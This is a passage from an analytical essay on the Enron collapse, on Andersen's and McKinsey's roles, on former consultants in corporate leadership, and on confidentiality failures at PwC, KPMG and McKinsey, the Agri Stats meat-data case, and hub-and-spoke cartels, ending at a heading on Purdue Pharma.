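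The estimate depended heavily on the forecast price of gas, and for distant years there was often no market price to check the forecast against. If Enron assumed that gas would cost $2.70 instead of $2.80, the recorded profit would rise by half, to $18.4 million, and nobody could prove the assumption wrong for years. A trader whose bonus was 5% of recorded profit would gain about $300,000 from the change.

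A company that records profits this way also finds it hard to keep growing. The contract in the example adds $12.3 million to profit when Enron signs it and much less in any later year, so Enron has to sign more or bigger contracts every year to keep its profits level. Gains that it had recorded but not yet received made up about a third of its pre-tax profit in 1999 and slightly more than half in 2000, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

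### Partnerships that hid losses and debt

Accounting rules required mark-to-market accounting for contracts like these, but the partnerships that Enron used to hide its losses and debt mostly broke the rules.

An American company could leave a special purpose entity (a separate business it dealt with for a limited purpose) out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity and risked money equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets. In 1997 Enron used a partnership called Chewco to buy out a pension fund's interest in a joint venture. Enron could not find an outside investor to put in the 3%, so it financed the purchase almost entirely with debt, but still left both Chewco and the joint venture out of its accounts.

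Enron's board later let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, run partnerships that did business with the company. In 2000 one of them, LJM2, helped create four entities called Raptors, which were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments. LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor as the independent owner, on the understanding that it would get about $40 million back within six months. After that, the Raptors held mainly Enron shares and rights to them. The Raptors promised to cover Enron's losses, and Enron counted the promises as income.

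Suppose a Raptor held $500 million of Enron shares and guaranteed investments worth $500 million. If the investments lost $300 million while Enron's share price halved, the Raptor would owe $300 million but hold only $250 million in shares. Even if it could pay, the money would come from Enron's own shares, so Enron still carried the risk. A hedge is useful only if its provider can pay when the investment fails, and the Raptor was likely to run short of money just when the investments lost value.

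*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, found that the Raptors accounted for more than 80% of reported pre-tax earnings in the second half of 2000. Chewco and LJM1, an earlier Fastow partnership, caused most of the remaining damage. The table shows how Enron corrected its accounts for those two in November 2001.

| Year | Net income first reported ($m) | Reduction ($m) | Reduction (%) | Debt added ($m) |
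|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 27 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 19 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 28 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 10 | 628 |

These corrections cut Enron's profit over the four years by about a fifth but left a profit in every year. In October, Enron had also closed the Raptors, taken a $544 million charge against earnings and reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Many of the underlying investments were bad too. In April, directors had heard that 64% of the company's investment portfolio was "troubled" or performing below expectations.

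Enron went bankrupt less than seven weeks after announcing the October losses. Its trading business needed customers to trust that it would honour its contracts and banks to lend it enough to settle its trades each day. Once they stopped trusting its accounts, it failed much as a bank does when its depositors panic. An ordinary pipeline company with the same false accounts would probably have had more time to recover. To that extent, the strategy McKinsey helped develop made Enron more fragile, though it did not require anyone to falsify the accounts.

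### What Andersen approved

Andersen's partners knew that Enron was taking risks with its accounting. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron work, met the board's audit committee. According to his notes, Andersen was "on board" with Enron's practices, but many of them "push limits". A colleague later confirmed through his lawyer that they had told the committee this, though the committee's chairman did not remember hearing those words. The Senate subcommittee found that Andersen suggested no changes and that no director asked for any.

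Two years later, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and described some of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling", but decided to keep the client. About a week later, Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed Enron's disclosures about the partnerships and would approve the accounts without reservation.

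Enron reported paying Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Joffe (2017) argues in *McKinsey beware* that these fees completely compromised Andersen's independence. The conflict was especially direct for the LJM and Chewco partnerships, because Andersen charged $5.7 million between 1997 and 2001 for advice on these transactions, then judged as auditor whether the accounting was correct. Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen had failed to meet its professional responsibilities.

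Enron's directors said they had relied on Andersen. When the finance committee considered the first Raptor, it heard that Andersen was "comfortable" with the deal. Andersen's approval again provided legitimacy, and it was more persuasive because directors expected an auditor to object if something was wrong. But the presentation also listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk, and the secretary noted that the Raptor "does not transfer economic risk". The Senate subcommittee therefore rejected the directors' claim that information had been kept from them.

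In September 2001 Andersen changed its mind about how Enron should account for the Raptors, and Enron closed them within weeks. This suggests that Andersen could have stopped them earlier. A company needs its auditor to approve its accounts, but it can ignore a strategy consultant. Andersen's part in the collapse is therefore easier to establish than McKinsey's, though another auditor might have approved the same accounts.

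In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. Neither decision was about the quality of Andersen's audits. By the time of the reversal, the firm had long since stopped auditing, and its other audit clients, including those with sound accounts, had been forced to find new auditors. A common advisor can harm many clients at once by collapsing, even if it gave most of them good advice.

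### McKinsey's defence

McKinsey's managing partner, Rajat Gupta, told *Business Week* in 2002 that the firm had done nothing related to the financial restructuring, disclosures or other issues that got Enron into trouble. But *The Independent* reported that he had been worried enough to have McKinsey's most senior lawyer review the firm's work for Enron.

The official findings don't contradict Gupta. Powers and colleagues discuss only Andersen and Vinson & Elkins when they summarise the failures of Enron's outside advisors. But Enron's board had asked them to examine the partnerships, and they did not investigate the causes of the bankruptcy or Enron's business decisions, so their inquiry would not have covered any bad strategic advice McKinsey may have given.

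Mattera points out that a 1997 article in *McKinsey Quarterly* favourably described Enron's use of off-balance-sheet financing. This is some evidence that people at McKinsey knew of the practice and approved of it. It doesn't show that they recommended it, or that they knew Enron would later break the rules. Companies can legally use such financing, and many did.

But strategy and accounting were hard to separate at Enron. A plan to sell billions of dollars' worth of power plants needs enough buyers, and Enron turned to its affiliates when it ran short of them. If McKinsey recommended the plan, it should have asked who would buy the plants. Its reports would show whether it asked, but a consultancy's reports belong to its client and rarely become public.

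Skilling is the strongest link between McKinsey and the collapse. In May 2006 a jury convicted him and Lay of fraud and conspiracy, as the Department of Justice's *Enron Trial Exhibits and Releases* records. However, he had left McKinsey almost ten years before Enron created the first Raptor. We can reasonably credit McKinsey with his gas bank, which he worked on as a McKinsey consultant, but we have much less reason to blame the firm's advice for what he did later as an executive.

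### McKinsey's other failed clients

Three other McKinsey clients got into serious financial trouble at about the same time: Swissair, the retailer Kmart and the telecoms company Global Crossing. Articles such as Global CEO's *McKinsey under Rajat Gupta* discussed them alongside Enron, which made it look as if McKinsey's advice was ruining companies.

We would expect several failures among McKinsey's clients even if its advice made no difference. Mattera writes that about three quarters of all large corporations were clients, so about three quarters of the large companies that failed would be clients by chance alone. We can learn very little from a list of four failed clients without knowing how many clients survived and how many other companies failed. Researchers would also need to know which companies were already in trouble when they hired McKinsey.

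The claim that these companies failed because of similar advice is weaker still. Swissair spent heavily on stakes in other airlines, a plan often attributed to McKinsey and almost the opposite of Enron's effort to own fewer assets. Kmart was losing customers to Walmart. Global Crossing had built fibre-optic cables in a market that soon had far too many. To show correlated influence, critics would have to find a recommendation that several of these companies received and that contributed to each failure.

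The energy traders are a better place to look for correlated errors, because they did pursue similar strategies. Dynegy was still strong enough in November 2001 to agree to buy Enron, so energy trading did not by itself bankrupt a company as Enron's false accounts did. But the Journal of Accountancy noted that investors soon marked down other companies that used complex finance like Enron's. Enron's rivals had become so similar to it, largely by copying it, that its failure damaged their reputations.

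### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In July 2002 the Senate subcommittee recommended barring auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit. Later that month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned much of this work. An auditor may no longer provide a listed audit client with bookkeeping, financial computer systems, valuations, internal auditing or management services, among other things. It may still sell some services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves.

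The Act didn't stop accounting firms from selling consulting to companies they don't audit. Several had already separated from their consulting businesses, with KPMG spinning off its arm in 2000 and IBM buying PricewaterhouseCoopers' in 2002, but by 2018 the Big Four were the world's four largest consultancies. The Act also didn't remove an auditor's fear of losing a client. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit alone in 2000, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors, although the Act gave that job to directors on the audit committee instead of managers.

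The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had little effect on strategy consultancies that do no auditing. They need no licence, and under the Act Enron could still have bought the same strategy advice from McKinsey, and had a McKinsey director attend its board meetings, without telling its shareholders.

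## Former consultants in corporate leadership

Jeffrey Skilling advised Enron before he joined it, and many other consultants have moved into management. A consulting project usually lasts less than a year, but consultants who become executives can spend decades using what they learned at the consultancy. A consultancy may therefore influence companies that stopped buying its advice long ago, or never bought it.

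### Up or out

McKinsey expects its consultants to become partners, on average within six years, or leave. This "up or out" rule dates back to Marvin Bower, who ran the firm from 1950 to 1967. Most consultants leave within a few years. According to *Talent trends in the UK strategy consulting sector*, a recruiter's study, people who join a British strategy consultancy from university stay 4.9 years on average. When consultants leave their first firm, 54% take a job in industry, 30% go into private equity and 13% move to another consultancy. Private equity firms buy and reorganise companies, so a consultant who joins such a firm may affect several companies at once.

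*The McKinsey CEO pipeline* (Umoh, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that McKinsey has about 40,000 employees and keeps track of more than 65,000 former ones. The firm often helps departing consultants find prominent jobs, announces their promotions in newsletters and holds about 180 gatherings a year for them. It expects the leaders of each division to look after its alumni, partly because these ties often lead to client work. Many of Umoh's figures come from McKinsey, which is or has been a sponsor of Fortune.

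### How many reach the top

The best counts for the United States are in *From Citi's Jane Fraser to Starbucks' Laxman Narasimhan, 47 Fortune 500 CEOs* (Umoh and Wahba, 2023) and The Economist's *Do consultants make good CEOs?* (2025). For Britain, the recruiter Movemeon (2025) looked at the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock exchange.

| Date | Companies | Consultancies counted | Chief executives who had worked there | Source |
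|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 500 most valuable in the US | McKinsey, BCG, Bain | 25 (5.0%) | The Economist |
| August 2023 | Fortune 500 | These three and others, such as EY and Accenture | 47 (9.4%) | Wahba |
| July 2025 | FTSE 100 | Any | 9% | Movemeon |
| August 2025 | 500 most valuable in the US | McKinsey, BCG, Bain | 36 (7.2%) | The Economist |
| September 2025 | Fortune 500 | McKinsey only | 18 (3.6%) | Umoh |

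McKinsey accounted for 24 of The Economist's 36, more than Umoh's 18, probably because Fortune ranks companies by revenue and The Economist by market value. *Rare Wisdom or Hot Air* (Distel, Schubert and Sofka, 2026) cites a Handelsblatt report that one in five top executives at companies in Germany's DAX share index had a consulting background in 2024. That figure covers all top executives, not just chief executives.

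The evidence on senior officials is much weaker. McKinsey's *Thirty thousand leaders* names a mayor of Calgary and an American representative to the United Nations among the firm's alumni, but individual examples don't show what share of such posts former consultants hold.

Companies other than consultancies also produce chief executives. General Electric and PepsiCo each had 15 alumni running Fortune 500 companies in 2025, according to *Want to be CEO?* (Umoh, 2025). *The new "CEO factories" and what they tell us about leading*, from Insight on Business, describes a Santa Clara University study that found that 36 companies had produced a fifth of the chief executives of the S&P 1500, a broad index of American companies, between 1992 and 2010. If boards stopped appointing former consultants, they might appoint more people from other companies with strong doctrines of their own.

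Even a small group of like-minded executives could make companies' errors noticeably more correlated. Suppose each of the 500 most valuable companies has a one-in-ten chance of making a mistake. If they decide independently, 50 err on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7. If the 24 run by McKinsey alumni all make the same choice, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation rises to 9.7. Real executives are much less alike than this, but about a third of the McKinsey alumni who run companies in the Fortune 500 or its global equivalent are in banking, insurance and payments, where one company's mistake can easily damage others.

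### Training or selection?

McKinsey's own records suggest that many of its alumni become chief executives. Among alumni now over 50, about 13% of those who left as entry-level analysts have been chief executive of a company, as have more than half of those who reached senior partner. These figures are less impressive if they include small companies that the alumni founded.

The bigger difficulty is selection. McKinsey told Wahba that it gets about a million applications a year for 10,000 jobs, so it hires people who might have reached the top anyway. The gap between analysts and senior partners doesn't measure the value of training either, because McKinsey selects again at every promotion. A fairer test would compare McKinsey's recruits with people who turned down an offer, though some of those people may have been less interested in running a company.

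The Economist compared shareholders' returns at companies run by alumni of the three strategy firms with returns at a similar mix of large American companies. From January 2010 the alumni's companies returned 677%, against 584% for the others, a difference of about 0.9 percentage points a year. The index weighted companies by value, so a few giants such as Alphabet may explain much of the difference. The Economist warned that other things can drive share prices.

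Former consultants also learn a lot elsewhere before they lead a company. None of Wahba's 47 chief executives went straight from a consultancy to the top job, and only three went straight into any company's senior leadership. Jane Fraser, who left McKinsey in 2004 and became chief executive of Citigroup in 2021, told Umoh that she could "absolutely not" have done the job without running businesses first.

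### The Swedish study

Distel and colleagues used official records on 99,927 Swedish firms to study what happens after a firm hires a former consultant as a manager. The records link employees to employers, so the researchers could follow people between jobs from 2007 to 2015. They included manufacturing and service firms that had more than five employees at least once, and left out consultancies and the public sector. A manager counted as a former consultant if they had worked as a manager or professional in a consultancy within the previous three years. Of the firms studied, 2,910 hired at least one such manager.

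Distel and colleagues found that firms whose growth had slowed were slightly more likely to choose former consultants over other managers. They then measured how often firms opened or closed plants, counting any site, including offices, as a plant. Each former consultant hired led to an estimated 0.59 more openings and closures the following year, compared with an average of 0.07 per firm. Hiring other new managers was followed by slightly fewer openings and closures. Each opening or closure raised the growth of value added per worker by 0.59 percentage points.

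Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35 percentage points of extra growth from reorganisation. Hiring a former consultant was also associated with another 5.38 points of growth unrelated to opening or closing plants, compared with 0.72 points for other new managers. Reorganisation, which Distel and colleagues examined most closely, therefore accounts for about 6% of the estimated gain.

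A total gain of 5.7 points seems too large for a single appointment, since it exceeds the 3.6% gain at the Belgian companies after a whole consulting project. One manager can make more difference in a small firm, and the average firm in the Swedish data had only 25 employees. But firms may also have hired former consultants when they were about to improve for other reasons.

Distel and colleagues tried to correct for this with a statistical model of which firms hire former consultants. The model relied on how often consultants in each region moved from one consultancy to another. Such moves should affect how easily a firm can recruit a consultant, and the researchers assumed that the moves had no other connection with the firm's performance. A regional boom could break that assumption by both encouraging consultants to change jobs and making local firms more productive. The researchers acknowledge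 that a natural experiment would have been better, but none occurred in the period they studied.

The effect on reorganisation was clear only in the first year after the appointment. Closures raised productivity growth significantly, while openings did not. Firms that hired former consultants did not change their number of employees, but the share with higher education rose by about one percentage point. Some of the gain in output per worker may therefore have come from employing better qualified people.

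The study also cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection, because it controls for the characteristics of the firms but not for how able each manager was before becoming a consultant. This distinction may not matter to employers, but it matters for assessing the consultancies' influence, since a consultancy that only picks talented people has not taught them a doctrine.

### Applying the doctrine

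Former consultants could extend their old firm's influence by applying its doctrine, by hiring the firm or by recruiting one another.

Many former consultants say they still use what they learned in consulting. Hal Lawton, who runs the retailer Tractor Supply, told Wahba that he uses a method for analysing problems that he learned at McKinsey 25 years earlier. Oliver Bäte of the insurer Allianz still thinks the ability to break a problem into parts and reassemble them into a solution is the most important tool. Two executives who use these methods can easily reach different answers.

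Shared methods could still lead executives to overlook the same things. Elizabeth Spaulding joined the clothing company Stitch Fix from Bain, became chief executive in 2021 and left within two years as sales fell. A retail analyst told Wahba that much of what she did looked like ideas from a spreadsheet, without a real understanding of how they would work in practice. His example was a cut in flexible working hours that angered the company's stylists. But this is one critic's opinion of one executive, and executives who have never been consultants make similar mistakes.

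Consulting practices also change when companies adopt them. For *Managers as consultants*, Sturdy, Wright and Wylie interviewed people in Britain and Australia who worked much like consultants inside their own organisations. The interviewees' project-based style of management mixed with the old hierarchy rather than replacing it, and created new tensions.

The Swedish study is the best evidence that former consultants behave differently from other managers, but it doesn't show that they behave alike. Their arrival was associated with both openings and closures, and the researchers did not test whether the firms that hired them became more alike. Former consultants also learned different things depending on when they left consulting. Someone who left in 1975 had probably learned to use portfolio matrices, while someone who left in 1994 had probably heard a lot about reengineering.

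### Hiring the old firm

Former consultants buy a lot of consulting. *When push comes to shove, where do alumni loyalties lie?* (Huntington, 2016) reports that 27% of the senior clients in an annual survey by the market research firm Source Global Research used to be consultants. A survey by the same firm found that 46% of alumni thought their former employer delivered more value than it charged for, compared with just over a third of other clients. Huntington adds that alumni are more likely to recommend a firm than people who have never hired it, but less likely than its long-standing clients.

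The best evidence about purchases, rather than opinions, comes from patent lawyers. *The Other Talent War*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of the patent work that Fortune 500 companies gave to outside law firms over five years. When a client hired a lawyer from one law firm, each competing firm's work for that client fell by about 11%. Hiring from other sources had no such effect. The loss was 50% if the lawyer arrived while the client's own legal staff was changing, probably because the new hire could gain influence more easily then. A competing firm lost very little if some of its own former lawyers already worked for the client.

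Loyalty is one explanation, but the new employee may also recommend the old firm because he or she knows what it does well. The size of the effect may differ in consulting, because a company's patent lawyers deal with outside law firms regularly, whereas a chief executive buys strategy advice only occasionally and may need the board's approval.

Former consultants may also be harder to sell to, because they know how consultancies set fees and can do some of the work themselves. In-house planners in English hospital trusts seem to have done some of this work.

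### Recruiting one another

The evidence is weakest for the idea that former consultants recruit one another. They have plenty of opportunity to do so at McKinsey's gatherings, and Fraser says that alumni help each other grow. But a consultant can also get a job through a client. Ryan McInerney advised Bank One and Visa while at McKinsey, joined JPMorgan's consumer bank when his former clients invited him, and later became chief executive of Visa.

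In Sweden, 95% of the firms that hired a former consultant as a manager did so only once. Distel and colleagues took this as a sign that firms were not recruiting repeatedly from consultancies. However, former consultants were so rare that we would expect few repeats anyway. If every firm had been equally likely to hire one, only about 1.5% of the firms that did so would have hired more than once, so the observed 5% is higher than chance. Large firms appoint more managers, which could explain the difference. A proper test would require knowing whether the person making the appointment was a former consultant, which the study did not record.

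Former consultants rise faster than other outside recruits once a firm has hired them. Each year 1.3% of those in lower management reached the top tier, compared with 0.7% of the other recruits. Favouritism by other former consultants could explain this, but so could ability or ambition.

### Shared skills and shared blind spots

On the most favourable reading, good management lasts longer when former consultants bring it to a company than when a consulting project does. The Indian textile plants often dropped good practices after a manager left, but a former consultant who stays in charge can maintain such practices and adapt them to the company.

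Appointing former consultants to corporate leadership can make a consultancy's advice less useful as a check on the client. Suppose a chief executive and the consultancy reviewing a plan each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time. If they miss flaws independently, both miss one only 4% of the time. If they learned to look for the same problems in the same way, both could miss one as much as 20% of the time, in which case the review would catch nothing the chief executive had missed.

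This situation may be common among McKinsey's large clients. Pooneh Baghai, a senior partner, told Umoh that every major client situation she works on involves at least one McKinsey alumnus. Some alumni were among the firm's loudest critics during its recent scandals. But a board whose chief executive came from McKinsey would probably get a more independent second opinion from someone who had never worked there.

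## Confidentiality when one advisor serves rivals

An advisor to competing companies may know the secrets of several of them, such as merger plans, so a company thinking of hiring one has to consider what its rivals might learn. Methods raise less concern. Few people object when executives who leave McKinsey take its methods with them, because a way of analysing problems isn't a secret.

An advisor can misuse what a client tells it in three ways. It can pass the information to other clients, use it for its own gain, or blend many clients' figures into advice that leads them all to act alike. Most safeguards are meant to keep information from reaching other clients.

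### Conflict checks, separate teams and waiting periods

A careful consultancy searches its records for conflicts before it accepts a project. If it already works for the new client's competitor, it can refuse the job, ask both clients for their consent, or use a different team. The two teams then keep separate files and agree not to discuss their clients with each other. Consultants who have finished a project may have to wait some months before they work for the client's direct rivals. Waiting protects information that soon goes out of date, such as next year's prices, better than lasting information, such as how a factory makes its product.

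These safeguards depend on people who have reasons to evade them. Partners who supervise several projects in one industry may see the work of teams serving rivals, and they share the profits from all of it. A conflict check finds only what somebody has recorded. Clients can't see whether a consultancy keeps its promises. The conflict is particularly awkward when a consultancy advises both a company and its regulator, as McKinsey did with Purdue Pharma and the Food and Drug Administration.

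### PwC and the Australian tax plans

From 2013 to 2016, the Australian Treasury consulted outside experts in confidence about laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. One of the experts was Peter Collins, PwC Australia's head of international tax. According to the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023), he had signed a confidentiality agreement but told colleagues what he learned, and some of them told clients and potential clients. PwC then helped companies sidestep a law that took effect in January 2016. It earned at least A$2.5 million from the first round of this work, which put A$180 million a year in tax at risk.

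The Treasury was not paying PwC for Collins's help, but the government was a large PwC client. When the case became public in January 2023, PwC had 188 federal contracts worth A$506.7 million, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). The known income from the leak was about 0.5% of that. Fear for its reputation did not stop the firm, even with so much to lose, perhaps because the partners who won the new tax work were not the ones who stood to lose government contracts.

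Collins did not act alone. The Tax Practitioners Board (2025), which regulates tax advisors, found that sharing confidential "intelligence" was widespread in PwC's tax and legal division, even though partners often reminded each other of its confidentiality. PwC named 63 people who had received at least one email containing secrets about the new law. It said that not all of them had done wrong, because the email went to two large distribution lists and didn't show that it broke a confidence. If so, the leak spread through the channels a firm uses to share ordinary knowledge.

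The government was slow to find out. By April 2016 the tax office knew that companies were trying to avoid the new law, and in late 2017 it found hints of a leak. Secrecy rules prevented it from giving the Treasury the details, and PwC claimed legal privilege over thousands of documents. In February 2018 Collins signed his third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury. The Tax Practitioners Board (2023) announced its sanctions almost five years later.

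Those sanctions included a two-year ban for Collins as a tax agent, and the corporate regulator later barred him from financial services for eight years. A professional body fined PwC A$50,000, the maximum, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The PwC breach of confidentiality obligations*. The commercial penalty was much heavier. PwC first planned to move its federal government work into a separate business with its own board, then sold its government consulting business in November 2023. It also agreed to stop bidding for federal contracts from April 2024 and did not resume until July 2025. In September 2025, the tax agent regulator barred PwC Australia's former chief executive, who had run the tax and legal division, from registering as a tax agent for four years. A police investigation was still open around the start of 2026, according to the Australian Department of Finance.

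KPMG's Australian firm had a similar scandal in 2026, this time over companies' secrets. A whistleblower alleged that the firm had used board papers from the property company Lendlease to support bids for the audits of Westpac and Dexus, according to The Business Times' *KPMG Australia COO steps down amid growing audit client leak scandal*. An internal investigation did not substantiate the allegations, and an outside law firm supported that finding. In May, KPMG Australia (2026) conceded that the investigation had lacked rigour and that staff had inappropriately shared client documents inside the firm, and its chief executive resigned. Accounting Times reported that KPMG later accepted that a senior partner had kept client information in an office locker, which the partner had denied; a conflict database would not have detected it there.

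Clients reacted strongly. The bank ANZ dropped KPMG after 57 years, according to The Business Times' *Australia's corporate regulator to share Big Four surveillance findings after KPMG scandal* (2026). The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* (2026) reports that KPMG agreed not to bid for new federal work, which brought in 9.5% of its revenue, until February 2027. The loss of reputation from a leak can therefore hurt a firm severely, but in both cases it came only after someone had exposed what the firm's own procedures had missed.

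### Trading on clients' secrets

Anil Kumar, a senior partner at McKinsey, sold clients' secrets to Raj Rajaratnam, a friend from business school who ran the hedge fund Galleon. According to *Former McKinsey Director Pleads Guilty in Manhattan Federal Court to Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2010), in 2003 Rajaratnam offered Kumar up to $500,000 a year. Rajaratnam paid an overseas entity through a Swiss bank account, and Kumar reinvested the money in Galleon in the name of his domestic worker.

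Kumar was advising the chip maker AMD on buying ATI, a graphics company. Galleon started buying ATI shares in March 2006 and sold them all in July, on the day AMD announced the deal, making $19.2 million. In October 2008 Kumar learned from a subsidiary of eBay that eBay would announce large layoffs the following Monday. He phoned Rajaratnam the next day, and Galleon made about $500,000 by betting against eBay's shares.

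Kumar received about $2.6 million in all. In a civil case he had to hand over that sum plus interest, $2.79 million in total, according to the SEC (2010). He pleaded guilty to criminal charges and testified against Rajaratnam and Rajat Gupta, McKinsey's former managing partner. In July 2012 a judge gave him two years' probation, a $25,000 fine and an order to forfeit $2.26 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Former McKinsey Senior Partner Anil Kumar Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2012).

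Separate teams and waiting periods could not have stopped Kumar, because he sold what his own clients had told him. An SEC investigation of Galleon in 2007 didn't stop him either. Rajaratnam just told him to find someone other than his domestic worker to hold the investment.

Kumar broke McKinsey's rules for his own benefit, whereas the MIO Partners case was about how the firm had organised itself. MIO is a McKinsey subsidiary that invests money for the firm's current and former partners and employees. The SEC's *McKinsey Affiliate to Pay $18 Million for Compliance Failures* (2021) says that MIO had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in companies that McKinsey was advising, and that some of the partners who oversaw its investments knew from their consulting work about unpublished results, mergers and planned bankruptcies. MIO paid the $18 million penalty without admitting or denying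 the findings.

The SEC penalised MIO for weak precautions but, as JD Supra notes, did not allege that MIO had traded on clients' secrets. Consulting.us' *McKinsey investment fund pays $18 million to SEC for compliance failures* quotes a reply to the order that makes the same point and adds that MIO had since strengthened its policies.

An advisor's investments can also distort its advice. When a consultancy helps a bankrupt company reorganise, the plan may affect how much each group of creditors recovers. Suppose the consultancy's fund owns bonds with a face value of $50 million. A plan that repays bondholders 45 cents on the dollar instead of 40 is worth another $2.5 million to the fund, probably at other creditors' expense. The SEC cited one bankruptcy in which a McKinsey partner's knowledge of an MIO investment created a risk of this kind.

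### Agri Stats and the price of meat

Agri Stats, a data company in Indiana, collected prices, output and costs from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sent them weekly reports. The processors bought the reports to compare themselves with each other, so Agri Stats was not betraying them. Any harm fell on the people who bought the meat. The U.S. Justice Department alleges that the exchange suppressed competition and raised prices for decades (*Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information*).

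Frequent reports can keep prices high because they expose anyone who cuts them. Suppose three processors each earn $1 million a week while prices are high. One that quietly undercuts the others earns $2 million a week until they notice and cut their own prices, after which each earns $0.4 million. If they take T weeks to notice, the processor that cut first earns, in millions of dollars over a year,

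2T + 0.4(52 − T).

The processor would have earned $52 million by keeping its price high, so undercutting pays only if T is more than 19.5 weeks. If a report exposes the cut after one week, it earns $22.4 million. None of the three then has a reason to cut its price, though they may never have discussed prices. The reports can also push prices up by showing the cheapest seller that it could charge more, as benchmarking does with executives' pay.

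The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Agri Stats' president said the company had been instrumental in making the chicken industry more efficient. This may be true even if the allegations are also true. A processor that learns it uses more feed per bird than its rivals can correct that, and customers may benefit. Customers are less likely to benefit when a processor learns that it charges less than its rivals, because it may then raise its prices.

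The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023 and proposed a settlement on 7 May 2026, the month the trial was due to start (Farm Policy News, *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing*, 2026). Agri Stats also settled lawsuits over chicken, pork and turkey (Neeley, *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case*, 2026). Under the federal proposal, the company would stop selling its sales reports in their current form and show competing processors non-public sales data only under certain conditions. It would also have to share most of its information with American meat buyers. Nobody admitted wrongdoing, and the settlement needed a court's approval after 60 days of public comment, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026).

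The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) objects that Agri Stats could still send consultants to competing processors if it promised they would not advise on prices, a promise the group calls unenforceable. The objection has some force, because a consultant who knows several rivals' figures can influence a client's prices without mentioning them, for instance by saying the industry has too many birds.

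### When a shared advisor becomes the hub of a cartel

American competition law forbids agreements that restrain trade, but it doesn't forbid companies from behaving alike. If five chemical makers separately take the same advice to raise prices, they have not broken the law as long as each decides for itself. They probably have broken it if the consultancy tells each of them that the others will raise prices too, and each goes ahead on that understanding. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke cartel. The advisor is the hub, its dealings with each client are the spokes, and the clients' agreement with each other is the rim.

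Competitors can form the rim without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, since each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan would work only if they joined in.

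Exchanging information can also break the law without any agreement on prices. Courts weigh the likely effects, which depend on how recent and detailed the figures are and how few companies dominate the market. Until 2023, guidance written for American health care, which other industries followed, generally treated a survey as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure and none accounted for more than 25% of it. The minimum number of companies matters because, with too few, one can work out a rival's figure from the average. If two companies' average cost is £50 and yours is £60, your rival's must be £40.

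Pricing software has raised the same questions. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using competing landlords' private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use such data to recommend a rent, and RealPage could train it only on private data at least a year old. By contrast, in August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same hotel-pricing software. The guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other, and the court held that competitors could each choose to license the same product.

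Competition law therefore does little about correlated errors. The three chemical makers that expanded at the same time would have acted lawfully if each had independently followed the same advice.

### Do rivals learn about each other?

Researchers know more about shared banks and auditors than about shared consultancies. The economists John Asker and Alexander Ljungqvist found that companies tend to avoid sharing an investment bank with others in their industry, but only where they compete directly. This is good evidence that companies fear leaks, but not that banks actually pass information to their clients' rivals.

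A takeover study by Dan Dhaliwal and colleagues comes closer to detecting a leak. The buyer and the target had the same auditor in nearly a quarter of the deals between listed companies, and in those deals buyers tended to pay a smaller premium over the target's share price. The pattern was stronger when the same local office audited both. We would expect this if auditors told buyers something useful about targets. But companies audited by the same local office are often neighbours, and a buyer may bargain better because it already knows the target well.

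### Hiring an advisor because it knows the industry

Consultancies can reply that clients want an advisor who has worked for their competitors. A hospital planning to reorganise its operating theatres would rather hire someone who has done it before, and the Treasury consulted people like Collins because they knew how companies would respond to a new tax law. A consultant's experience need not include secrets. Someone who has worked for three airlines may know how to get a plane ready for its next flight in half an hour, and can teach this to a fourth airline without revealing where the others plan to fly.

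Each client would like to learn from the companies its consultancy advised earlier, without later clients learning from it. A client can try to arrange this by paying the consultancy not to work for named rivals for a year or two. If every client did so, consultancies would have less experience to sell.

Confidentiality also makes advice less accurate when it prevents a consultancy from using one client's results to advise another, because clients lose the benefit of pooled evidence. Consultancies face this tradeoff when they decide which client data their AI tools may use. Clients could keep much of the benefit of pooling by agreeing to share how past decisions turned out while keeping current prices and future plans secret.

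## Purdue Pharma and the liability of advisors

An advisor that keeps every client's secrets can still help one of them harm the public. McKinsey's work for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, is the best evidence on whether the law or reputational risk would stop such an advisor. McKinsey and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on a 71-page account of that work, the *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which quotes many of the consultants' emails.

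### Fifteen years at Purdue

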